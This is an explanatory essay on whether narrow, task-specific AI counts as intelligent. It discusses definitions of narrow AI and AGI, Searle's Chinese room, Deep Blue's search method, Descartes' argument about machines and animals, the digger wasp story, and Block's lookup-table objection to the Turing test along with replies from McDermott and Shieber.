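# Narrow AI and general intelligence: whether task-specific systems count as intelligent

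## The meaning of narrow AI, general intelligence and strong AI

Narrow AI performs only one function or a few closely related ones. A chess program is the usual example. A person, by contrast, can learn chess, cook a meal and find the way to city hall. Researchers call this wider capacity "general intelligence", meaning the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, including unfamiliar ones. They call a machine that has it, usually at about the human level, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

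People have long disagreed about whether a program that beats every human at chess is at all intelligent. Part of the disagreement is about words, because writers use "narrow", "general", "weak" and "strong" in several different senses.

### Kurzweil's definition of narrow AI

The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined narrow AI in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* as AI that carries out "a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence", and matches or beats people at it (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). He thought such systems were already everywhere. In a magazine essay from the same year, he listed programs that route e-mails and phone calls, diagnose heart disease, land aircraft and make investment decisions (excerpted in Treder, 2005, *Advanced Human Intelligence*).

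The definition has three parts, and they do different work.

The first part of the definition is the specific function. According to the course text *Narrow AI vs. Artificial General Intelligence*, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by a brute-force search through millions of positions. It could do nothing but play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add the converse case of a self-driving car, which cannot make a legal chess move when a chessboard is held up to its camera. They think this part of the definition is what separates narrow from general intelligence. That seems right, since a general system could satisfy the other two parts as easily as a narrow one.

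The second part, that the function "once required human intelligence", concerns the history of the task. Multiplying long numbers is one example. Müller points out in *Philosophy of AI* that until about 1945 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. A pocket calculator therefore meets Kurzweil's definition, though it now sounds odd to call one AI. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly complained that once a thing works, nobody calls it AI any more. But the fact that people needed intelligence to do a job doesn't show that a machine needs it too, since the machine may do the job in a quite different way. A reader can therefore accept Kurzweil's whole definition and still deny that narrow AI is intelligent.

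Kurzweil's definition also requires performance at human level or better. It therefore excludes a chess program that loses to beginners, even though that program has exactly the same range as Deep Blue. The definition combines how much a system can do with how well it does it, although the two can vary separately. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris separated them. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, they graded systems on six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and sorted them separately into narrow and general types. Under a scheme like this, the weak chess program still counts as narrow, but at a low level of performance.

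### The origin of "artificial general intelligence"

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper prepared for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud was worried about the arms races that new technologies might set off. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, from managing a mine to planning a battle. He cared about whether such systems could replace people, and wrote that they need not be modelled on the brain or be conscious.

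The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did most to spread the phrase, had not seen Gubrud's paper when he adopted it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people, so he e-mailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, but he preferred it to the other suggestions. One of his reservations was about the word "general", since every real system will handle some kinds of problem better than others. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates his popularising of the term to 2007.

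At that stage, only a minority had adopted the phrase. Müller describes them as wanting AI research to return to the goal of creating intelligent machines, while keeping the technical methods that the rest of the field was using for more modest goals.

The phrase has since escaped them. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, calls the current definitions "all over the map", and three examples are enough to show the spread:

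- Google DeepMind, in a 2025 statement that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Human ability is the yardstick here, and the word "most" leaves room for gaps.
- Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves suggest that a system has general intelligence to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different surroundings. This makes it a matter of degree, with no finishing line, and apes presumably have some of it.
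- *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of Marine Corps University, equates AGI with an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive abilities of humans" in all relevant domains. Most writers would call that superintelligence.

A machine that matched a competent office worker at nearly every mental task but surpassed the best people at none would be AGI by the first definition and have a good deal of general intelligence by the second. It would fall far short of the third. Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, prompted by OpenAI's suggestion that its new model Astra might amount to AGI, reports that people have lately come to confuse generality with superhuman ability. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Musser writes that the pioneers saw AGI as a stage that machines would pass through on the way to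 something higher.

### Searle's weak and strong AI

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle drew a different distinction, between two claims about what computers have to do with minds. Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets psychologists state their hypotheses precisely and test them. Strong AI is the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind, with understanding and other mental states, and that its program explains how human thinking works. Searle did not object to weak AI, but he thought strong AI was false.

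Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants, including questions about things the stories left unsaid. According to Searle, supporters of strong AI held that such a program understood the stories. In what became known as the Chinese room argument, he replied that a program only handles symbols by their shape, and that this is never enough to know what the symbols mean.

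"Narrow" and "general" describe systems, such as Deep Blue, which is narrow, whereas weak and strong AI, in Searle's sense, are claims. It therefore makes no sense to call a machine "weak AI" in his sense, though many people treat "weak" as another word for narrow and "strong" as another word for general.

Specific cases also show that a system's range is a separate matter from whether it has a mind. If strong AI is true, a narrow system could have a mind. Schank's program handled only a single kind of story, yet supporters of strong AI said it could understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that, on the strong view, a computer that makes clever chess moves really is playing intelligently. Searle, in his thought experiment, assumes that the machine's answers are as good as a native speaker's and still concludes that it understands nothing.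 If he is right, neither better performance nor a wider range would by itself give a machine understanding.

Kurzweil is partly responsible for the confusion, because he used "strong AI" to mean "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence", as The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) records. This made it the opposite of narrow AI. Goertzel disliked this usage because it invites people to call existing systems "weak", which seemed to him an unfair description of Deep Blue, "a rather strong chess player". He also objected that it conflicts with Searle's usage. Goertzel slightly misstates Searle's definition, though. He takes strong AI to be the hypothesis that a system which *behaves* as if it has a mind should be assumed to have one. Searle's definition concerns running the right *program*, and two systems might behave alike while running quite different programs.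 From here on, this report uses "strong AI" and "weak AI" only in Searle's sense.

Understanding also seems separate from consciousness. Searle came to link the two closely in his later work. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who rejects the link could hold that a program creates understanding without conscious experience, or that an advanced robot has the consciousness of a dog but understands no language.

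### How a language model is trained

A calculator, Deep Blue and the restaurant-story program each do one thing. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and Astra, is harder to classify as narrow or general because of how it is trained.

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Its developers cut a huge body of text into tokens (words or parts of words) and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. For every position in the text, the network outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The training software then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the text is "the capital of France is Paris", the penalty at "Paris" is about 0.69 if the network gave that token a probability of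 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The software works out whether raising or lowering each adjustable number slightly would reduce the penalty, changes all the numbers accordingly, and moves on to more text. After enough rounds, the network predicts well. To generate text, the network outputs probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

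After this first stage, a network can continue documents but is not yet very good at answering questions. Developers therefore usually train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task. These attempts receive scores from human raters, a second model trained on human ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. The software then adjusts the network's numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

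A language model could be called narrow if judged by the first stage of its training, since predicting the next word is as specific a function as choosing the next chess move. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, accepts the comparison but argues that the task is special, because doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and because people can ask for an open-ended range of things in words. Kurzweil's phrase "specific function" leaves unclear whether to count the task a system was trained on or the tasks it can perform afterwards. This hardly mattered in 2005. The two counts agree for a calculator or Deep Blue but differ enormously for a language model.

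### Range and understanding as separate questions

The table below crosses the range of a system with the question whether it understands anything.

| | Without understanding | With understanding |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A pocket calculator. For Searle, also Deep Blue and the restaurant-story program | Deep Blue and the restaurant-story program, if strong AI is true of them |
| **General** | A current language model, for those who accept its range and deny that it understands | A human adult. A current language model, for those who grant it both |

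Hardly anyone disputes that a calculator is narrow and understands nothing, or that a human has general intelligence and does understand. Searle wrote that his adding machine understands nothing, and his opponents are mostly concerned with more sophisticated systems. The dispute is over whether any narrow system understands. Searle would deny on principle that Schank's program does. One might also deny it because perhaps nobody can know what a hamburger is without knowing something about hunger, money and cooking, in which case understanding even one topic requires fairly broad knowledge.

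Philosophers disagree about whether a system could have general intelligence without understanding. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. If the states inside a machine with very wide abilities played all the roles that understanding plays in a person, a functionalist would say that the machine understood. Searle would say that it might still understand nothing. Gubrud's definition allows machines to lack consciousness and any other competence "not strictly relevant to their application", but he does not say whether understanding is relevant to an application such as running a factory.

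Language models are the only example whose row and column are both contested. Some people think language models have neither general intelligence nor understanding, and would move them to the top left, beside the calculator.

The table also makes these distinctions look sharper than they are. Range comes in degrees, and Searle agrees that understanding does too. He understood English fully, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. He claimed that the programmed computer's understanding is zero, like his own understanding of Chinese.

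Asking whether a system is intelligent therefore means asking at least three things: how well it performs, how wide its range is, and whether it understands what it is doing. A pocket calculator beats everybody at arithmetic but can do almost nothing else. The first large language models, by contrast, were general though "barely articulate", in Musser's description. Searle and his critics disagree even about what would count as evidence of understanding, since he holds that perfect answers prove nothing until we know how the system produces them.

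## Whether skill at one task is intelligence

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), the philosopher René Descartes argued that a machine could outdo people at many things without having a mind. He imagined machines that look like human beings and copy our actions as closely as possible. Wheeler (2008) points out in *God's Machines* that Descartes published the book more than 300 years before the founders of AI did their work.

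Descartes thought that two tests would still distinguish such machines from people. The first is conversation. A machine might utter words, and even cry out that it is hurt when touched in a certain place, but it could never arrange words in new ways to answer whatever people say to it, as even the dullest person can. The second is the range of things it can do. The machines might do many things as well as we do, or better, but they would fail at others, and those failures would show that they acted "solely from the disposition of their organs", meaning the arrangement of their parts, and not from knowledge.

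He applied the range test to animals as well. Many animals do certain things better than people but show no skill in others. If their best performances proved that they had minds, he argued, they would have more reason than any of us and would surpass us in everything. He concluded that they have no reason at all, and compared them to a clock, which measures time more accurately than people can.

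The range argument has four premises:

1. Reason is a "universal instrument", which whoever has it can use on every occasion.
2. A machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each particular action.
3. No machine could in practice have enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life.
4. A machine that fails at some things was not using reason in the things it did well.

The claim that each action needs its own arrangement of parts is false of computers, though it was reasonable for the clockwork figures of Descartes's day. The same processor can run a payroll program and a chess program. The chess program doesn't have a separate part for each position either. It uses one procedure to choose a move in any position, including those nobody has seen before. A language model uses a single network to translate, answer questions about law and write computer code.

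Descartes called it only "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough different arrangements of its parts to act as we do in every situation. The phrase then meant impossible for practical purposes, so he was predicting what people could build. His prediction has failed for conversation, since current language models give apt replies to nearly anything a person types, whether or not they understand it.

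Descartes's claim about reason may mean that people can apply reason to any problem, with varying success, or that reason enables them to cope with every problem. People can't cope with every problem. Most of us cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in our heads, and bats find their way by echoes far better than we do. But if a reasoning being can fail, a machine's failure doesn't prove that it lacks reason. Descartes could reply that the kind of failure matters. A person who has never played checkers can ask for the rules and make a start, whereas Deep Blue could not play checkers even badly. This argument is better than the one he gave, and it counts against Deep Blue's having any general capacity to reason.

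Descartes's comparison with a clock still leaves open what happens inside the machine when it plays chess. He treats reason as one thing that a being either has or lacks, so he takes failure in one place as proof of its absence everywhere. That premise looks much weaker if intelligence has many dimensions, as the psychologist Gary Marcus says in a remark quoted in Cycleback's *Examining the Intelligence in Artificial Intelligence*. A machine or an animal could then have some of it without the rest. The clock shows that outdoing people at one task is poor evidence of ability at others, but not that everything with a narrow range works as mindlessly as a clock.

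### The task-based definition

AI researchers have mostly judged machines by what they can do, rather than by what they cannot, as Descartes did. According to a definition commonly credited to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, AI is the attempt to get computers to do things that we would call intelligent if a person did them. Kurzweil's definition of narrow AI is similar, and so are several dictionary definitions that Cycleback collects. He notes that most of the dictionary definitions mention only tasks that require intelligence in people and don't call the machines themselves intelligent.

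This works well as a description of a line of research, because it gives engineers a goal and leaves them free to choose the method. But like Kurzweil's definition, it doesn't establish that the machine itself is intelligent. That would follow only if *every* way of doing the task needed intelligence, and many tasks can be done without it. A navigator who works out the time from the height of the sun needs tables, trigonometry and care, whereas a clock gives the time with a falling weight and some wheels. In the extreme case, a lookup table, which is a stored list pairing every possible input with an output, could do the task without working anything out.

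The inference from skill to intelligence has some force when nobody knows another way to do the task. In 1900, a spectator who saw a cabinet play good chess would have been right to suspect an intelligent player, and the chess "automata" of the period did have a person hidden inside. But the inference weakens once someone builds a machine that does the task differently, as happened in chess with Deep Blue.

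### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue combined stored knowledge with an enormous search. It had a database of grandmaster games from the previous hundred years, including all of Kasparov's, according to the magazine article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*. IBM hired one grandmaster full-time and later brought in three more to guide changes to the software. The team put even more effort into speed, and ran the program on a 32-processor supercomputer that they had turned into almost a dedicated chess machine.

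A chess program of this type starts from the current position and generates every legal move, then every legal reply, then every answer to those replies, down to some depth. At that depth, it applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number by adding up points for things like the pieces each side has left and the safety of the kings. It then works backwards, assuming the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the machine.

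Suppose the machine can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluation function gives +3 and −5 for the positions after A, and +1 and 0 for those after B. Move A could lead to the best of the four positions, but a good opponent would choose the reply worth −5. The worst outcome after B is 0, so the machine plays B. If it has already examined B when it finds the −5 reply to A, it can reject A without examining the other reply.

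Such shortcuts matter because the number of possible positions grows so fast with each move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three for each side) leads to some 1.8 billion final positions. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two. Deep Blue would therefore take about nine seconds to go through all the positions six moves ahead, and about three hours for eight moves.

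### Did Deep Blue think about chess?

The AI researcher Drew McDermott thought that skill at one task counted as intelligence, up to a point. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), the long version of a piece for the New York Times, began by agreeing that the machine was not really intelligent, because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up, or talk about the game it had just won. But McDermott rejected the more popular reason for calling it unintelligent, which was that it searched "blindly" and did not understand the position. He argued that any successful explanation of intelligence will have to break it down into smaller steps that are not intelligent. The brain presumably works this way too, since no single neuron shows any intelligence.

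He also asked how people know that grandmasters don't examine millions of positions. People usually answer that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so, but people are unaware of most of what goes on in their brains. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mainly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions he has studied. We call it insight because the right position simply occurs to him, but we would call a computer blind if we watched it make the same 10,000 comparisons.

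McDermott compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. He said chess masters could read the record of its calculations, which was why IBM would not give Kasparov the logs during the match. By the end of the article he called Deep Blue "a 'little bit' intelligent", because it had a great deal of knowledge about a very small area.

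McDermott's point about small steps is sound, but it doesn't prove his conclusion, because unintelligent parts can make up an unintelligent whole, such as a clock, as well as an intelligent one. His example of the 10,000 positions is also limited. If a person and a computer use the same method, it would be odd to call only one of them intelligent, but McDermott himself doubted that grandmasters search as Deep Blue did. The airplane comparison works for flying because flying just means moving through the air in a certain way, whatever the method. Whether thinking is also independent of method is in dispute.

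Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, said that there was "no psychology at work" in it. The text that reports his remark, reproduced in a mailing-list post called *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, adds that Deep Blue did not learn about its opponent as it played, and that it "doesn't think, it reacts". "Reacts" seems wrong, because Deep Blue, unlike a thermostat, compared the consequences of its possible moves before it made one. The remark about learning is more serious, and anticipates the AI researcher François Chollet's later distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one.

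The difference in speed also counts against calling Deep Blue intelligent. Deep Blue examined about 100 million times as many positions per second as Kasparov but won the six-game match by a single point, so Kasparov must have got vastly more out of each position he considered. Much of what people admire in great players is the ability to see which few moves deserve attention, and Deep Blue largely used speed to make up for lacking it.

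A less convincing argument is that any intelligence Deep Blue showed belonged to the engineers and grandmasters who prepared it. Kasparov had teachers too, but people don't credit them with his games. And none of IBM's four grandmasters could have beaten him in a match.

### The AI effect

Many people regarded chess as a good test of intelligence until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Their change of mind is a standard example of the AI effect, the habit of no longer treating a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. McCarthy reputedly complained about this habit. The same thing happened with arithmetic and with reading printed text. Researchers did it too. *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), a collection of workshop papers from AAAI, the main American association for AI, includes "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

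On one reading, people change the standard for intelligence once machines meet it. The philosopher Barry Dainton, whom Cycleback quotes, calls this habit a bias and thinks computers may have made more progress than their critics admit. People have an obvious motive for it. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, an essay about Kasparov's contest with the machine, says that "humanity's self-image as uniquely or supremely intelligent" was apparently at stake.

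On the other reading, people learned that skill at chess was a poor sign of intelligence, at least in machines. They had valued it as a sign because they expected humans with the skill to have other abilities too, such as planning well or learning quickly. Deep Blue had the skill without most of those abilities. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a reason to expect this in another remark that Cycleback reproduces, warning that setting a single landmark goal tends to produce narrow and inflexible systems. Engineers who need only win at chess will use whatever method works, and they have no reason to build in anything else.

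Both can happen at once, and we can tell them apart by asking what the critic thinks the machine is missing. If a critic says that Deep Blue can't play checkers, we can test whether the next machine has that ability. But the objection "that's just computation," on its own, applies to every computer ever built, however capable. McDermott's reply about small steps works well against this second objection but hardly addresses the first.

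Whether a critic has changed standards also depends on what they said beforehand. Descartes could dismiss success at chess without changing his standard, since he had already allowed that machines might beat us at particular tasks. Conversation is more awkward for his followers, because he treated apt speech as what separates people from parrots. Anyone who now refuses to count it in a machine should be able to say what it was a sign of in people and why it isn't a sign of the same thing in a machine.

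### The wasp and the cricket

Descartes used animals to argue that narrow competence is mere mechanism, and twentieth-century writers on the mind found what seemed a perfect example in digger wasps of the genus *Sphex*. A female paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, this happened forty times in a row. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

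Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story back to its source and found that it was at best half true. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported forty repetitions with one wasp in 1879. But wasps from another colony of the same species began dragging the cricket straight in, some after only two or three attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a different species. Their wasp gave up the inspection after four removals on one day, four on the next and seven on the last day of the experiment. She could evidently change her behaviour, though she doesn't seem to have remembered the lesson overnight. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source mentioned it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

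Later studies had equally mixed results. Jane Brockmann published the most thorough one in 1985. She tested 31 wasps and moved each one's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve repeated the inspection every time, ten stopped repeating it, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. The visit also serves a purpose for some wasps of a related genus, which need to enter the burrow to turn round.

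The cricket test also covers a very small part of what these wasps do. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends and his wife studied a species in which each female looks after several nests at once. She visits a nest, checks the larva and the caterpillars left for it, and adjusts how much food she brings for the rest of that day and even the next. *The cognitive map debate in insects* (Dhein, 2023) describes the continuing dispute over whether insects also have map-like knowledge of their surroundings.

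The wasp is still not a general intelligence. She provisions nests, and nobody has taught her to do anything very different. But her behaviour shows that "narrow" can mean having few functions or being able to carry them out only while circumstances stay the same. The wasp has few functions but adjusts fairly well within them, unlike a clock, which has one function and doesn't adjust at all. If narrow competence in animals ever counts as intelligence, it is because of this adjustment. Finding a mechanism behind the behaviour wouldn't rule out calling it intelligent. Baerends explained both the wasps' rigidity and their flexibility by a hierarchy of internal states, each of which allows some actions and excludes others.

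Keijzer suggests that the story lasted because it suited people with opposing views. Fabre, who believed that God had created each species with its instincts, could use it to separate insects from people. Wooldridge and Dennett could use it to argue that people are mechanisms too. Both sides drew large conclusions from a single failure in an artificial situation, as Descartes did with his machines.

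### All, none or some

On one view, any skill at a task that takes intelligence in people is intelligence, however narrow the skill. This view is consistent, and it protects against the bias that Dainton describes. But it implies that a pocket calculator is intelligent, and so is a clock, at least when it replaces a navigator. A defender can reply that they have only a tiny amount of intelligence. But then "intelligence" just means skill, and we would need a new word for what Kasparov has and the clock lacks.

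Others hold that *no* narrow skill is intelligence. Descartes thought so because he believed that reason is either universal or absent. McDermott's opening remark about Deep Blue suggests the same conclusion for a different reason, that breadth is the essence of intelligence. This second view is partly a decision about how to use the word, and a reasonable one if what matters is whether a machine can replace people across many jobs. It is less helpful for animals, since it puts the wasp that keeps track of several nests in the same class as the clock. It is also hard to apply to a machine that gains skills one at a time, because no single addition seems enough to make the machine intelligent.

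The remaining view, which McDermott settled on with his "little bit", is that *some* narrow skill is intelligence. It fits the cases best, since it can distinguish both Deep Blue and the wasp from the clock. But its supporters have to say which skills count and why, and they may not agree. If the criterion is comparing the consequences of possible actions before choosing one, Deep Blue qualifies easily and the wasp may not. If it is changing one's behaviour when the usual routine keeps failing, Brockmann's ten wasps have a better claim than Deep Blue, which relied on its programmers for that. Neither criterion depends on how high a system scores, so applying them means finding out how it gets its results.

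## Whether the method behind the answers matters

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machines that does not depend on how they arrive at their answers. He thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes an interrogator who questions a person and a machine in another room, knowing them only as X and Y. The machine's goal is to be mistaken for the person, while the person tries to help the interrogator tell which is which.

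Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the human from the machine after five minutes. These figures are part of his forecast, and the test itself can be longer or stricter. The forecast was too optimistic, since the programs entered in competitions in the 1990s were easy to detect. Language models do far better. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person, and picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

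Turing claimed that if a machine passes his test, we have good grounds to think it intelligent. He did not claim that every intelligent machine would pass. An honest one might fail by admitting that it is a machine. Philosophers often discuss a stronger claim under his name, that the right behaviour is *enough* for intelligence, whatever produces it.

### Block's improved version of the test

Before trying to refute the stronger claim, the philosopher Ned Block revised Turing's test. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) objects that Turing's version relies on human judges, who are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA mostly looked for key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Judges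 can also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

Block therefore removed the judge and supposed that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without relying on the idea of intelligence. He doubted that anyone could, but he wanted to make his opponents' position as strong as possible. He also required sensible replies to anything the other party *might* say, because a system could get through a single conversation by luck. Finally, he asked only for the capacity to reply sensibly, which a paralysed person who cannot reply still has, as does a clever person who is playing dumb.

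On the resulting definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to answer any sequence of remarks sensibly. This is a form of behaviourism, the view that having a mind consists in behaving, or being able to behave, in certain ways. Behaviourism about pain fails because a good actor can behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any. The same objection doesn't work against this definition, because it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence in reply to every possible remark without being intelligent.

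### A machine that looks up every reply

Block described a machine that would do it. His instructions are simple, although nobody could carry them out:

1. Set a time limit, such as an hour. People can type only so many words in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. Pick out every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. Block imagines a large team of programmers doing this, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say at each point.
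3. Store all these conversations in a list.
4. When the interrogator types a remark, find the stored conversations that begin with it, choose one at random and print its second line. When the interrogator answers, find the conversations that begin with those three lines, choose one and print its fourth line. Continue in this way until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible reply to everything, so it satisfies the definition. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand, as a reply to exactly that conversation. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays well against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in the game against the other.

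Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, had not thought of its moves in advance. Block accepts that if people ever build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence will belong to the machine, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents.

The list would be too long to store in the observable universe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible 100-word sequences. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole sequence, we would need 10³²⁰ universes. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but the list would still be too long without them. For an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, with only 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each sentence, Block gets 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

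He also describes a smaller version, a branching tree that stores only one reply to each remark, so the number of branches depends only on what the interrogator says. If the interrogator supplies 50 of the 100 words, the tree has 10²⁰⁰ branches, which is still far too many to store.

### Why being impossible to build does not matter to Block

Block says the machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence *is*. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, then anything with that capacity must be intelligent, including things nobody could build, so a single imaginary exception is enough to refute the definition.

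A behaviourist might reply that the definition is meant to be more like a scientific law. Block answers that nobody has given a reason to think such a law would help psychology. He adds that physics prevents us from building the machine, for example by limiting how much information fits into a given space. If those limits were different, human psychology could stay the same, and the machine would still be an exception to the supposed law.

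This argument works against the definition, but it is much weaker against Turing's own claim about good grounds. A forger who could copy any banknote atom by atom would show that looking right doesn't make a note genuine, but if no such forger could exist, shopkeepers could still rely on how notes look.

Block calls his conclusion "psychologism", the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could reply alike in every possible conversation even if only one of them is intelligent. The doctrine excludes only systems that work in a certain way, so it doesn't imply that an existing machine is unintelligent unless that machine works that way.

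Block's argument does not imply that a mind must work like ours to be intelligent. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films and write for their journals. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours, as if their designer had made a different choice at every stage. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent.

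Block says the Martians have a certain "richness" of information processing that the machine lacks. This richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, but he admits he can't say much more. He doesn't need to in order to refute the definition, since we can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without knowing exactly what life is. But anyone applying his argument to a real machine needs to know how much richness is enough.

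### Is there a line between a trivial mechanism and a real one?

Drew McDermott, who had called Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent, thought Block had dismissed the table too quickly. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) imagines a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. He leaves aside whether the program has conscious experiences. It reads a remark, updates its stored information, replies and waits for the next remark.

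Programmers often use software that rewrites a program to run faster without changing its results. It commonly replaces a repeated step with several copies in a row. Since Aunt Bertha's conversation lasts only an hour, such software could in principle write out every repetition, and then a separate instruction for every remark the interrogator might make. The result would be Block's table. McDermott finds no plausible point in this process at which the program stops being intelligent. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table.

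Suppose the interrogator says, "My name is Pradeep," and later asks, "What's my name?" An ordinary program saves the name and uses it when needed. The table has no place to save it, so it has one branch for Pradeep, another for Fred, and so on for every name, with the right answer already written in each.

McDermott is right that no single rewriting step marks a boundary, but small steps can still add up to a real difference, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Each step guarantees only that the replies stay the same, and whether the same replies are enough for intelligence is the point in dispute. The steps also plausibly remove something that matters. The original program works out its replies during the conversation, whereas the final program only looks up replies that the rewriting software worked out in advance.

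His argument does show that a table could exist without anyone having thought up its replies, so we can't always credit its performance to clever programmers. Block had allowed for this in a footnote, where he wrote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into being through a "cosmic accident", because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind. Block's case therefore depends on how rich the processing is, and that was the idea he could say least about.

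### Could a conversation expose the table?

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber grants that Block is right in principle, but argues that an ordinary conversation can still rule out such a machine. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) borrows the idea of a proof with a small, calculable chance of error. Suppose we test a machine on 100 randomly chosen sequences of remarks, and it replies sensibly to at least 75. If it could handle no more than half of all possible sequences, the chance of doing this well would be below about 1 in 500. With 1,000 sequences at the same success rate, that limit falls to about 1 in 10²⁷. We can therefore be almost certain that the machine has a general ability to reply sensibly, even to remarks we never tried.

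Shieber then works out how long a conversation a table could cover. The number of entries doubles with each additional bit of information in the conversation. He very generously estimates that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits, which a table would use up after about 665 bits of conversation. An English word carries roughly five bits, so that is about 133 words, or 40 seconds at 200 words a minute.

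Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowers the limit further by accounting for the time signals need to cross such a vast memory. The longest test any table could pass is then about 27 seconds. A table with a radius of one mile, storing a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, could pass only tests shorter than six seconds.

Block had considered a definition that excludes any method whose demands grow this fast. He replied that anyone who adopts it has conceded his point, since the new definition depends on how the machine produces its replies. That is correct, and Shieber accepts it. But Shieber also shows that for machines in our universe, behaviour can be very good evidence about method. He claims no more than that, and his argument doesn't exclude other unintelligent methods that need less memory.

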